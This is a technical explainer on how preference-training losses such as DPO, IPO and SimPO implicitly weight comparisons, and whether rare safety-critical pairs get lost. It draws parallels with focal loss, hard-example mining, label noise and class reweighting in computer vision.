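# Which comparisons dominate preference training, and whether rare ones get lost

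## How a preference loss decides how much each comparison counts

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using comparisons between answers instead of texts to imitate. This usually comes after pretraining on a very large body of text and after supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce good answers. Each comparison, or preference pair, consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which a human rater or another model has marked as better. The better answer is called chosen and the other rejected.

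A dataset of such pairs may consist mostly of comparisons decided by accuracy, tone or length, with a handful involving requests where a bad answer could get someone hurt. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, a single number averaged over all the pairs. With the most common method, all pairs count roughly the same in the very first step. After that, the loss multiplies each pair's influence by a factor that depends on how well the model has already learned the pair, and some pairs come to count a hundred times more than others.

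### From comparisons to a loss

The usual mathematics of comparisons goes back to a 1952 paper by R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry. In the Bradley–Terry model every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) compares the scores to Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their wins and losses.

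Developers don't observe these scores directly, but they can estimate them with a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. They train it so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which for one pair means reducing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). In the classic procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, and add a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training.

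Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on a piece of algebra. The RLHF objective has a known best solution: a model that gives each answer the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. The setting β (beta) fixes how strongly the penalty ties the model to the reference. Solving that equation for the score gives

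r(x, y) = β × log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β × log Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability for the same answer, and Z(x) is the rescaling term. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer and far too expensive to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the two answers in a pair share a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is the margin m:

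m = β × ( log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

The margin m is beta times how much more the chosen answer has gained in log-probability than the rejected one, relative to the reference model. The DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(m). This has the same form as the reward-model loss, but the scores come from the language model's own probabilities.

Plain DPO works offline, from a fixed set of pairs. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) notes that iterative versions have since scored higher on academic benchmarks. In controlled experiments, Zhang traced much of that advantage to an explicit preference model that the iterative procedure adds.

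### The gradient and the implicit weight

The gradient of a pair's loss shows how that pair affects the model. It measures how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. Training takes small steps against the gradient. Deriving the gradient requires only the chain rule.

1. The loss −log σ(m) has the slope −σ′(m)/σ(m) with respect to the margin. The sigmoid's own slope is σ′(m) = σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), so this simplifies to −(1 − σ(m)). Since 1 − σ(m) = σ(−m), the slope is −σ(−m).
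2. The margin depends on the parameters only through the model in training. The reference model is frozen, so its two terms contribute nothing, and the gradient of the margin is β × [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)].
3. Multiplying the two gives the gradient of the loss:

∇loss = −β × σ(−m) × [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)]

A step against this gradient raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected answer's. The bracket gives the direction of the step, and the factor σ(−m), a number between 0 and 1, scales its strength. This factor is the implicit weight. It is implicit because it follows from the logarithm and the sigmoid in the loss and is not set by hand.

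| Margin | Implicit weight | Shift in the log-probability gap at beta 0.1 | The same at beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | −30 | −6 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 30 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 50 | 10 |

The model starts training as an exact copy of its reference, so every margin is initially 0 and every pair has weight 0.5. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) gives a compact derivation and adds that the weight falls continuously as the margin grows, with slope −σ(−m)σ(m). The weight never reaches 0 or exceeds 1, so a pair the model gets increasingly wrong can at most double its starting weight. If an iterative method renews the reference model at each round, all margins return to 0 and all weights to 0.5.

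The same rule applies to reward models. *APLOT* (2025) analyses a Bradley–Terry reward loss that requires the preferred response to outscore the other by a margin. It finds that pairs far below the margin give a strong training signal and pairs well above it give almost none.

The last two columns of the table show what a margin means in practice. Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts. With a beta of 0.1, a margin of 3 requires the gap between the two log-probabilities to widen by 30, which multiplies the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one by about ten trillion. The change per token is small, because a log-probability is a sum over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer. For two answers of 200 tokens each, a shift of 30 comes to 0.15 per token.

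Beta therefore changes how much pairs count relative to each other, as well as scaling the whole gradient. If one pair's gap has widened by 10 in the right direction and another's has moved by 10 in the wrong direction, their margins at beta 0.1 are 1 and −1, and the second pair weighs 2.7 times as much as the first. At beta 0.5 the margins are 5 and −5, and the ratio is 148. *ξ-DPO* (2026) proves that, for a related loss that uses average log-probabilities, a larger beta likewise makes the weight of learned pairs decay more sharply and strengthens the updates on wrongly ordered ones.

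Rafailov and colleagues call this weight important and report that a naive version of their method without it can make the language model degenerate. As evidence, they show outputs from unlikelihood training, a baseline that raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one without a weight that shrinks. When summarizing two Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" over and over. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the unlimited push against the rejected answer. A log-probability has no lower bound, so a loss that rewards lowering it at a constant rate can always be reduced by lowering it further.

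Two sample outputs are weak evidence about the shape of the weight curve. They fit the simpler idea that the push has to fade or stop at some point. Losses with quite different curves can be used to test that idea.

### What the margin leaves out

The weight depends only on the margin, but a large margin doesn't necessarily mean that the model now prefers the chosen answer. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether the chosen answer has become more likely relative to the rejected one since training began, which the sign of the margin shows, and whether the model gives the chosen answer the higher probability. If the model doesn't, the pair is misranked.

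Suppose the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability 20 higher than the chosen one. The pair starts with weight 0.5, the same as every other pair, despite this large error. Training then closes half the gap. With beta at 0.1, the margin is 1 and the weight has dropped to 0.27, but the rejected answer is still about 22,000 times more probable under the model. By the time the two answers are equally probable, the weight is down to 0.12. Rafailov and colleagues describe the weight as higher when the reward estimate is wrong. This is correct, but that estimate is the margin, not the model's actual ranking of the answers. Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely corrects misranked pairs.

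A growing margin does not guarantee that the chosen answer becomes more likely. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, which can widen while both probabilities fall, as long as the rejected answer's falls faster. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained small models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to a low of 0.03, averaged over ten runs. Such a pair can have a large margin, and therefore a small weight, even when the chosen answer has become very unlikely.

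A low margin is ambiguous too, because the pair may be mislabelled. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that DPO makes its strongest updates on pairs where the model does worse than its reference, and that mislabelled pairs tend to be among them. If a rater clicked the wrong answer, the pair's margin will stay low in a model that has learned well from the other pairs, so its weight will stay high. Houliston and colleagues consider strong updates on low-margin pairs useful when the data are plentiful and well labelled, but harmful when the labels are wrong or the two answers hardly differ. They use outside estimates of uncertainty to weaken the updates on doubtful pairs.

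### Other losses and their weight curves

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of losses, including DPO's, as functions of the margin. The implicit weight on a pair is the negative of the function's slope at that pair's margin. The paper requires a valid loss to slope downwards at a margin of 0, so each loss gives all pairs the same positive weight at the start of training, when every margin is 0. The losses differ in how the weights change as the margins move away from 0.

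The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), gives a comparison a weight of 1 while its margin m is below 1 and a weight of 0 once it reaches 1. It comes from *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), which appeared shortly before DPO. In the original version, this term compares the raw log-probabilities of the two answers without a reference model, so a pair that the model already separates by the required distance contributes nothing from the first training step. A second term keeps the model close to good reference answers.

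Zhao and colleagues trained summarisation models this way, and an automatic judge preferred the summaries to human-written ones in 82 to 86% of cases, against 45% for the model after supervised fine-tuning alone. So a loss can work without a smoothly fading weight, provided that the weight drops to zero at some point. The second term may explain part of this result, since it also restrains the model.

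Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose IPO, which uses a squared loss. In the scaled form of Tang and colleagues, the loss is (m − 1)² and the weight is 2(1 − m). The weight falls linearly as m increases, reaches zero at the target of m = 1, and is negative beyond it, so training lowers m for pairs that have passed the target.

The reason for a finite target is how people collect preferences. Suppose ten raters compare the same two answers, eight prefer A, and the dataset records all ten judgements. The eight pairs push towards A with a combined weight of 8σ(−m), the other two push towards B with 2σ(m), and these weights balance when m = log 4, about 1.4. Most datasets, however, record only one verdict for each pair, so no opposing verdict offsets it and DPO has no finite balance point. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that a true preference of 80% can easily appear as 100% in a small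 sample, and that the best solution under DPO then gives the losing answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of beta. IPO stops at its target even when the recorded preference is unanimous.

SimPO (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) keeps the logistic shape but changes its input. It drops the reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length. The margin m is β (beta) times the difference between these averages, and the loss subtracts a fixed amount γ (gamma) from m before applying the sigmoid. The weight becomes σ(γ − m), which is DPO's curve moved to the right by γ, so a pair's weight falls to one half when its margin reaches γ. Meng and colleagues generally found good results with γ between 0.5 and 1.5 and β between 2 and 2.5. As γ increased, answer quality rose at first and then declined.

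Dropping the reference model also means that pairs under SimPO start with unequal weights. From the first step, pairs that the model orders wrongly by average log-probability have higher weights than those it orders correctly.

| Margin, as each method defines it | DPO | Hinge, target 1 | IPO, target 1 | SimPO, gamma 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1 | 8 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 0.73 |
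| 0.5 | 0.38 | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 | −4 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0 | −8 | 0.02 |

Only weights in the same column can be compared, because a different step size can cancel any constant factor between columns. The methods differ in how they treat a pair that the model gets wrong. A pair at a margin of −3 weighs no more than a pair at 0 under the hinge loss, but four times as much under IPO, where the weight keeps growing as the margin falls.

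Tang and colleagues also list loss functions that nobody had yet used for preference training. With the exponential loss, the weight is e^(−m), which reaches about 20 at a margin of −3. By contrast, the weight of the Savage loss, which is known for its robustness to outliers, peaks at a margin of about −0.7 and declines as the margin becomes more negative, so pairs that the model gets very wrong lose influence. Which loss is better depends on whether the pairs that the model keeps getting wrong are valuable or mislabelled, and it's impossible to tell which from the margin.

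The choice of curve has had a modest effect on overall quality. Tang and colleagues found similar trade-offs between performance and closeness to the reference across their variants once they had tuned beta for each. Meng and colleagues report bigger differences on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions where an automatic judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. With a Mistral base model, the length-adjusted win rates were 11.8% for IPO, 15.1% for DPO and 21.5% for SimPO. But SimPO scored 11.9% without its division by length, so most of its lead came from that division and not from the shifted curve. These results are all averages over general requests, so any of these losses could greatly help or hurt a small class of comparisons without noticeably changing the average.

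### Count, weight and gradient size

A pair's implicit weight is only one factor in its influence. For a whole kind of pair, the total pull on the model is roughly

number of pairs × average implicit weight × average gradient size

where gradient size means the length of the bracket in the DPO formula, ∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected). The product is exact if all the pairs of a kind push in the same direction, and an overestimate if they partly cancel one another.

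Gradient size can vary for reasons unrelated to a comparison's importance, such as answer length. DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so longer answers receive larger updates and can dominate training, as Meng and colleagues point out. SimPO counteracts this by dividing by length. Under DPO, a rare kind of pair with short answers would receive smaller updates as well as fewer of them.

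Pairs also act on one another, since they all change the same parameters. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* works with a simplified model in which each pair has a fixed vector δ, the difference between the features of its two answers, and the margin is beta times the product of δ with the trainable parameters. A step of size η on pair j moves the parameters by ηβσ(−m_j)δ_j. It follows that the same step changes the margin of any other pair i by

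ηβ² × σ(−m_j) × (δ_i · δ_j)

When the dot product δ_i · δ_j is positive, the two vectors point in broadly similar directions, and training on pair j also helps the model rank pair i correctly. When it is negative, training on pair j undoes some of what the model has learned from pair i. When it is zero, training on one pair doesn't affect the other. The model may therefore need almost no gradient from a rare pair to learn it, if many common pairs have a positive dot product with it.

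### Hard, rare and safety-critical pairs

These formulas help distinguish three properties that are often confused in discussions of preference data. A hard pair is one that the model learns late or not at all, so its loss stays high while the loss on other pairs falls. A rare pair belongs to a kind that makes up a small share of the training data. A safety-critical pair is one that could lead to serious harm if the model ranks it wrongly.

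A comparison's rarity, difficulty and importance for safety don't imply one another. A comparison that ranks a polite refusal above instructions for making a nerve agent is safety-critical and, in most datasets, rare. It may be easy, because a model that has learned to refuse other dangerous requests needs little further training to refuse this one. A comparison between two nearly identical summaries of a forum post can be common, harmless and very hard. A question about how two medicines interact might be rare, hard and dangerous to get wrong.

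The standard DPO loss reflects a comparison's difficulty through the margin and its frequency through the number of such pairs in the average. It has no term for stakes, so replacing the nerve-agent pair with one about comma placement that had the same margin and gradient would produce the same update.

Developers can make high-stakes comparisons count more by collecting more safety-critical pairs or by multiplying the loss on those pairs by an explicit factor, as object-detection researchers did for hard examples. They can also use Offset DPO, a variant that Houliston and colleagues describe, which requires a larger margin between two answers when an external reward model scores them far apart. But a strong preference doesn't necessarily mean high stakes, since raters may feel strongly about a rude answer that harms nobody.

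### An example with 990 common pairs and 10 rare ones

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, 990 of a common kind and 10 of a rare kind, and all gradients have the same size. The model learns the common pairs steadily, while the rare pairs stay at a margin of 0.

| Margin of the common pairs | Total weight of the 990 common pairs | Total weight of the 10 rare pairs | Rare share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
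| 0 | 495 | 5 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 374 | 5 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 47 | 5 | 9.6% |
| 5 | 6.6 | 5 | 43% |

At the start, the rare pairs' share of the total weight matches their share of the data, which is one per cent. That share has hardly changed when the common pairs reach a margin of 0.5, but by a margin of 5 it is 43%. It grows because the weight on the common pairs falls, while the weight on each rare pair (third column) stays the same. Many optimisers, including the RMSprop that Rafailov and colleagues used, magnify the effect because they divide each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. When the common gradients shrink, the same rare gradient can produce a larger step.

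The rare pairs may be stuck because the common ones oppose them. Suppose the ten rare pairs' vectors all have length 1 and point in the same direction, and the common pairs' vectors have a slightly negative dot product with that direction. At the start, an average dot product of −0.01 is enough to cancel the rare pairs' own pull, because there are 99 common pairs for each rare one. Cancelling it takes an average of −0.11 at a common margin of 3, and −0.75 at a margin of 5, which is close to direct contradiction. Opposition that is strong enough to hold the rare pairs back early can therefore become too weak later, if the common margins keep growing.

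Other losses shift weight to the rare pairs at different rates. With the hinge loss, the rare pairs' share of the weight stays at 1% until the common pairs reach the target, then jumps to 100%. With IPO, their share is 2% when the common pairs are halfway to the target and 9% when they are nine-tenths of the way there. SimPO shifts the weight more slowly than DPO. With a gamma of 1 and all pairs starting at a margin of zero, the rare pairs' share is 5.8% when the common pairs reach a margin of 3 and 29% when they reach 5.

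The example makes DPO look better by assuming that all the common pairs are easy. If a tenth of them, 99 pairs, are also stuck at a margin of 0, because they are hard or mislabelled, the rare share is only 8%, not 43%, when the remaining 891 reach a margin of 5. Even if those 891 pairs had no weight at all, the rare share would not rise above 9.2%. The stuck common pairs take most of the freed weight because the loss gives more weight to pairs the model has not learned, whether they are rare or common. If the rare pairs are easy and keep pace with the common ones, their share stays at 1% throughout, which does no harm.

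Large margins also take a long time to build. For a single pair with a constant gradient, the margin m grows at a rate proportional to σ(−m), so the time to reach it is proportional to m + e^m − 1. Reaching a margin of 3 takes about 19 times as long as reaching 0.5, and reaching 5 takes about 133 times as long. Common pairs that reinforce one another reach these margins sooner, but their growth still slows. Few developers have a reason to train that long. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO reached its best performance on dialogue fairly quickly, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a standard defence against overfitting. If a run ends while the common margins are near 0.5, the rare pairs' share is still little more than the 1% they began with.

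## Object detection: focal loss and the search for hard examples

Computer-vision researchers dealt with a similar imbalance years before anyone trained language models on preference pairs. An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a photograph and names them. It does this by scoring a very large number of candidate regions, nearly all of which show only background, such as sky or grass. Each easy background region adds little to the training loss, but together they can outweigh the few regions that contain an object.

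### Training on the regions with the highest loss

*Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) reports that detectors that slide a window across the image can face up to 100,000 background examples per object. Two-stage detectors reduce this imbalance by first proposing a few thousand promising regions and then classifying only those, but there can still be about 70 background regions per object.

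The standard remedy dates from the 1990s. Sung and Poggio trained face detectors by running the current model over more images, collecting its false alarms and adding them to the training set. Stopping to collect examples is too slow for deep networks, which need hundreds of thousands of small training steps. Online hard example mining (OHEM) therefore makes the selection within each step:

1. The network computes the loss on every candidate region in two images, about 4,000 regions in all.
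2. The algorithm sorts the regions by loss. Where several overlap heavily, it keeps only the one with the highest loss, so that one mistake doesn't count many times.
3. The network trains on the 128 regions at the top of the list and ignores the rest.

Fast R-CNN, the detector that Shrivastava and colleagues modified, drew its 128 regions at random, at a fixed ratio of one object region to three background regions. OHEM raised its score from 67.2 to 69.9 on the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark and from 19.7 to 22.6 on the larger COCO benchmark. These scores are average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. On VOC 2007, the score for bottles rose from 37.8 to 46.5, while the score for aeroplanes fell from 74.6 to 71.2.

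Easy regions have small gradients anyway, so Shrivastava and colleagues also tested whether selecting the hard ones was necessary. Training on 2,048 regions per step without this selection gave 68.7 on VOC 2007, which means roughly half of the improvement came without selecting hard regions.

"Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining" also argues that OHEM needs no fixed ratio of objects to background, because the loss on a neglected class would rise until the algorithm selected it. This gives some hope for rare examples in general, but only if the neglected class becomes one of the hardest. A rare class with a moderate loss could go unselected indefinitely if there were always 128 harder regions.

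### The focal loss

One-stage detectors skip the proposal step and classify about 100,000 regions per image directly. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, kept all of these regions in training and changed the loss instead. Let p be the probability that the model gives to a region's correct label. The usual cross-entropy loss is −log p, and the focal loss multiplies it by a factor that shrinks as p approaches 1:

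focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × log p

The focusing parameter γ (unrelated to the γ in SimPO) controls how strongly the focal loss down-weights easy examples. At γ = 0, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy.

The connection to DPO is close. If x is the model's score in favour of the correct label, then p = σ(x), and the implicit weight under cross-entropy is 1 − p = σ(−x). This is DPO's weight curve, with x in place of the margin. Under the focal loss the weight becomes

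(1 − p)^γ × (1 − p − γ × p × log p)

Suppose an image has 100,000 easy background regions, each with p = 0.99, and 100 hard object regions, each with p = 0.1. With γ = 2, the focal factor is 0.01² = 0.0001 for an easy region and 0.9² = 0.81 for a hard one.

| Total over the group | 100,000 easy regions | 100 hard regions | Hard regions' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, cross-entropy | 1,005 | 230 | 19% |
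| Loss, focal (γ = 2) | 0.10 | 187 | 99.9% |
| Implicit weight, cross-entropy | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| Implicit weight, focal (γ = 2) | 0.30 | 110 | 99.7% |

Cross-entropy gives each hard region 90 times the weight of an easy one, but there are 1,000 easy regions for every hard one. The focal loss cuts the easy regions' total weight by a factor of about 3,300 and slightly increases the hard regions' total.

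Lin and colleagues tested focal loss on COCO with a one-stage detector called RetinaNet. They also varied a class weight α, which multiplies the loss on object regions, while 1 − α multiplies the loss on background regions.

| Focusing parameter γ | Class weight α on objects | AP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 30.2 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 31.1 |
| 0 | 0.999 | 25.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 32.9 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 34.0 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 32.2 |

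The best focal setting beat the best class-weighted cross-entropy by 2.9 points. With a deeper network, the focal loss scored 36.0 and the best version of OHEM scored 32.8, so giving easy regions less weight worked better than discarding them. A hinge loss, which gives easy regions no weight, made training unstable. Training with plain cross-entropy diverged until Lin and colleagues initialised the network to give every region a 1% chance of containing an object.

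The exact shape of the focal curve mattered little. A variant that multiplies the score by 4, with the loss −log σ(4x)/4, reached 33.9. Its weight is σ(−4x), a steeper version of the cross-entropy curve. Quadrupling beta in DPO steepens the weight curve in the same way, if the developer reduces the step size to match.

Although these results are now dated, *A comprehensive overview of deep learning models for object detection from videos/images* (2026) still presents the focal loss as the remedy for the imbalance between objects and background in one-stage detectors.

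### Separate corrections for rarity and difficulty

The class weight α corrects for rarity using only a region's label, while the focal factor corrects for difficulty using only how well the model classifies the region. In the COCO results, correcting for difficulty mattered more.

An α of 0.999 would almost exactly offset the ratio of about 1,000 background regions per object, but it scored five points worse than equal weights. As γ increased, the best α fell from 0.75 to 0.25, which gives an object region a third of the weight of an equally hard background region. The focal factor had already discounted the easy background, so giving objects extra weight for being rare was no longer necessary.

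Lin and colleagues examined a trained detector and found that raising γ hardly changed how the loss was distributed among object regions, but concentrated nearly all the loss from background regions on a small, hard fraction of them. Some of the weight taken from easy common examples therefore went to hard common examples.

In image classification, the balance between the two corrections can be reversed. *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (Cui, Jia et al., 2019) addresses datasets in which a few classes have most of the images. The obvious correction, weighting each class by one over its number of images, wrongly treats the thousandth photograph of a cat as being as informative as the first.

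Their alternative assumes that a class contains N distinct prototypes and that each new image either repeats one already covered or adds a new one. If the images so far cover E prototypes, the next is new with probability 1 − E/N, and the expected coverage grows to 1 + E × (N − 1)/N. Repeating this for n images gives the effective number

E_n = (1 − b^n) / (1 − b), where b = (N − 1)/N

Cui and colleagues weight each class by 1/E_n. At b = 0 all classes get the same weight, and as b approaches 1 the weights approach inverse frequency. (They write b as β, which is unrelated to DPO's beta.) If one class has 50 images and another has 5,000, each image in the smaller class gets 2.5 times the weight of an image in the larger one at b = 0.99, 20 times at 0.999 and 79 times at 0.9999.

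One test of this used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with the training data thinned so that the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. The test set stayed balanced. Training with ordinary cross-entropy gave an error rate of 29.64%, and focal loss with γ = 1 gave 29.62%, so focusing on hard examples made almost no difference. Adding class-balanced weights to the same focal loss reduced the error to 25.43%.

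But large weights on tiny classes can increase error. CIFAR-100 has 100 narrower classes. When its largest class had 200 times as many examples as its smallest, setting b to 0.9999 raised the error of that focal loss from 64.4% to 76.4%. Cui and colleagues suggest that narrow classes have fewer distinct prototypes, so weights close to inverse frequency overcorrect.

### Mislabelled examples also look hard

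An image of a cat with the label "dog" has a high loss in any model that has learned what cats look like, so a method that searches for hard examples will also find labelling errors. A robust loss gives less weight to examples with large errors in case they are outliers, and Lin and colleagues describe the focal loss as the opposite of this.

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, measured how much wrong labels hurt different methods of selecting training examples. They gave each CIFAR-10 training image a 10% chance of having its label switched at random. At every step they drew a large batch of images and trained on only a tenth of it, comparing several ways of choosing that tenth.

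| How they chose the training images | Accuracy, clean labels | Accuracy, 10% label noise |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 87% | 85% |
| Highest loss | 90% | 28% |
| Highest reducible loss | 91% | 91% |

Selecting the images with the highest loss helped slightly on clean data but ruined the model on noisy data, because the selected images were overwhelmingly mislabelled. The test is harsh because the share of corrupted labels matches the share of images selected, so mislabelled images alone can fill nearly every batch. The damage was smaller with real labelling errors. On Clothing-1M, a dataset of a million shop photographs labelled from the surrounding text, selecting by highest loss gave 65% accuracy, compared with 70% for random selection.

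The reducible loss in the last row is the paper's proposed remedy. The method first trains a small model on separate data, then subtracts that model's loss on each image from the current model's loss. The difference stays small when the label is wrong, because neither model can predict it, but is large for a hard image with a correct label, which the small model can often get right.

This remedy can select too few rare examples. When Mindermann and colleagues made some classes rare in both the training data and the separate data, the small model learned those classes poorly too, and the method picked somewhat fewer of their images than random choice would have. Plain high-loss selection picked more of them. They suggest that a better-balanced separate set might correct this.

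Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) had already pointed out in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* that imbalance is a reason to favour examples with high loss, while label noise is a reason to favour those with low loss, so neither rule works for a dataset with both problems. They propose learning the weights from a small set of clean, balanced examples. At each step, a training example gets weight in proportion to the dot product of its gradient with the average gradient of the clean set, or no weight if the product is negative. Examples therefore count more when learning them also helps the model on the clean set.

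Ren and colleagues ran a test that is particularly relevant to detectors, because annotators overlook objects and leave them in the background. They changed 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 to a single "background" class. Ordinary training reached 59.5% accuracy, and training with example weights learned using ten clean images per class reached 86.7%. But an ordinary model that was stopped early and then fine-tuned on the same clean images reached 85.2%, so most of the benefit came from having clean labels. They estimate that their weighting roughly triples the training time.

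*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) used a small clean dataset to learn a curve that turns an example's loss into a weight. Higher-loss examples got more weight when the data was imbalanced and less when it was noisy. On Clothing-1M, the weight rose and then fell as the loss increased, much like the weight curve of the Savage loss.

Their comparisons also suggest that the objection applies less to the focal loss than to strict selection. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels randomised, the focal loss reached 76.0% accuracy and plain cross-entropy 68.1%. With 60% randomised, the focal loss was slightly behind, at 51.9% against 53.1% for cross-entropy. One possible reason is that the focal loss's weights are bounded, so a mislabelled example can't crowd out all the others, as it can when a method trains only on the top-ranked examples.

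Discarding every example with a high loss does not solve the problem either. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) notes that correct and incorrect labels can be hard to tell apart, and that correctly labelled examples with large losses help a model generalise. *Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) notes that a mislabelled image may also contain useful information.

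### From image regions to preference pairs

DPO and cross-entropy weight examples by difficulty along the same curve, so the mathematics of focal loss carries over directly. In the earlier example with 990 common pairs and 10 rare ones, adding a focal factor with γ = 2 would increase the rare pairs' share of the weight from 9.6% to about 90% when the common pairs reach a margin of 3. At a margin of 0.5, where a short training run might end, the share would rise only from 1.3% to 2.1%. No curve, however steep, can give a rare pair more weight than a common pair stuck at the same margin. FocalPO, a later preference loss, reverses the focal factor and favours pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

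The correction for rarity is harder to transfer to preference training. A detector's training data identifies which regions are objects, so a developer can count them and set α. A preference pair's label shows only which of two answers is better, and neither "first" nor "second" is a rare class. To use class-balanced weights, the developer would first have to sort the pairs into categories, such as medical questions or requests for weapons, and the weights would depend on the choice of categories. Even well-chosen weights may lose their effect in long training.

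Label noise is also a more serious problem for preference data. People rarely disagree about whether a photograph contains a bus, but they often disagree about which answer is better. Pairs labelled against the majority view tend to keep a high weight, as mislabelled pairs do, but they may record a sincere preference, so a developer can't simply treat them as errors. A small set of carefully checked comparisons could help to distinguish useful hard pairs from mistakes, as the clean images did for Ren and colleagues, but someone would first have to decide whose judgements to include.

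## Cats and dogs: when reweighting stops making a difference

Class weights, such as those of Cui and colleagues, are useful only if they change what the model ends up learning. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this with weights of up to 256 to 1. The weights strongly affected the model early in training, but the effect faded as training went on.

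### The experiment

Byrd and Lipton trained a small neural network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They kept the weight of one class at 1 and reduced the weight of the other to 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256, then swapped the classes. With the unweighted case, this made 17 weightings. They trained the network with each weighting from nine random starting points, for 1,000 passes through the training data.

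At a weighting of 256 to 1 in favour of dogs, the loss on one dog image counts as much as the same loss on 256 cat images. Early in training, the share of test images that the network classified as dogs rose with the weight on dogs. After 1,000 epochs, that share had no clear relation to the weights, even on images of trucks and other things the network had never seen.

The differently weighted networks also usually agreed on individual images. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote of the nine runs for each weighting. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, and 74% did so for images from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes. Runs that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% and 71% of the time. The comparison slightly favors their conclusion, because voting reduces random variation in the first pair of figures but not in the second. Agreement also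 can't fall below half when there are only two labels. Even so, changing the weights by a very large amount affected the labels about as much as changing the random starting point.

The effect also faded with a different optimiser, with cars and trucks instead of cats and dogs, and with wrong labels on 5% of the training images. It faded again when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing. With the more extreme weights, the model's predictions took over 100 epochs to settle. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so the weights would still matter in normal use.

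L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, preserved some of the weights' effect to the end of training, but dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton point out that with L2 regularisation, the effect of a given weight depends on the strength of a seemingly unrelated penalty, and it's unclear how to choose that strength.

Removing examples did have a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton discarded some of the images of one class, the network classified more test images as the other class, and reweighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance.

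Vo (2025) repeated much of this in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, with weights of up to 128 to 1. By about epoch 230, all the networks classified half of the cat and dog test images as dogs. L2 regularisation again preserved some of the effect of reweighting when the training data were balanced, but reweighting didn't help when they were imbalanced, with or without L2.

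### Why the effect fades

A simple model often can't classify every training example correctly, so the weights determine which mistakes it makes. Vo demonstrated this with two interlocking crescents of points. Logistic regression can only draw a straight boundary, and each weighting put that boundary in a different place, however long the model trained. A small neural network could separate the crescents completely, and its final predictions didn't depend on the weights.

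A network that can fit every example doesn't have to fit some worse to fit others better. Many different boundaries bring the loss close to zero under any weighting, so low loss alone doesn't determine which one training finds.

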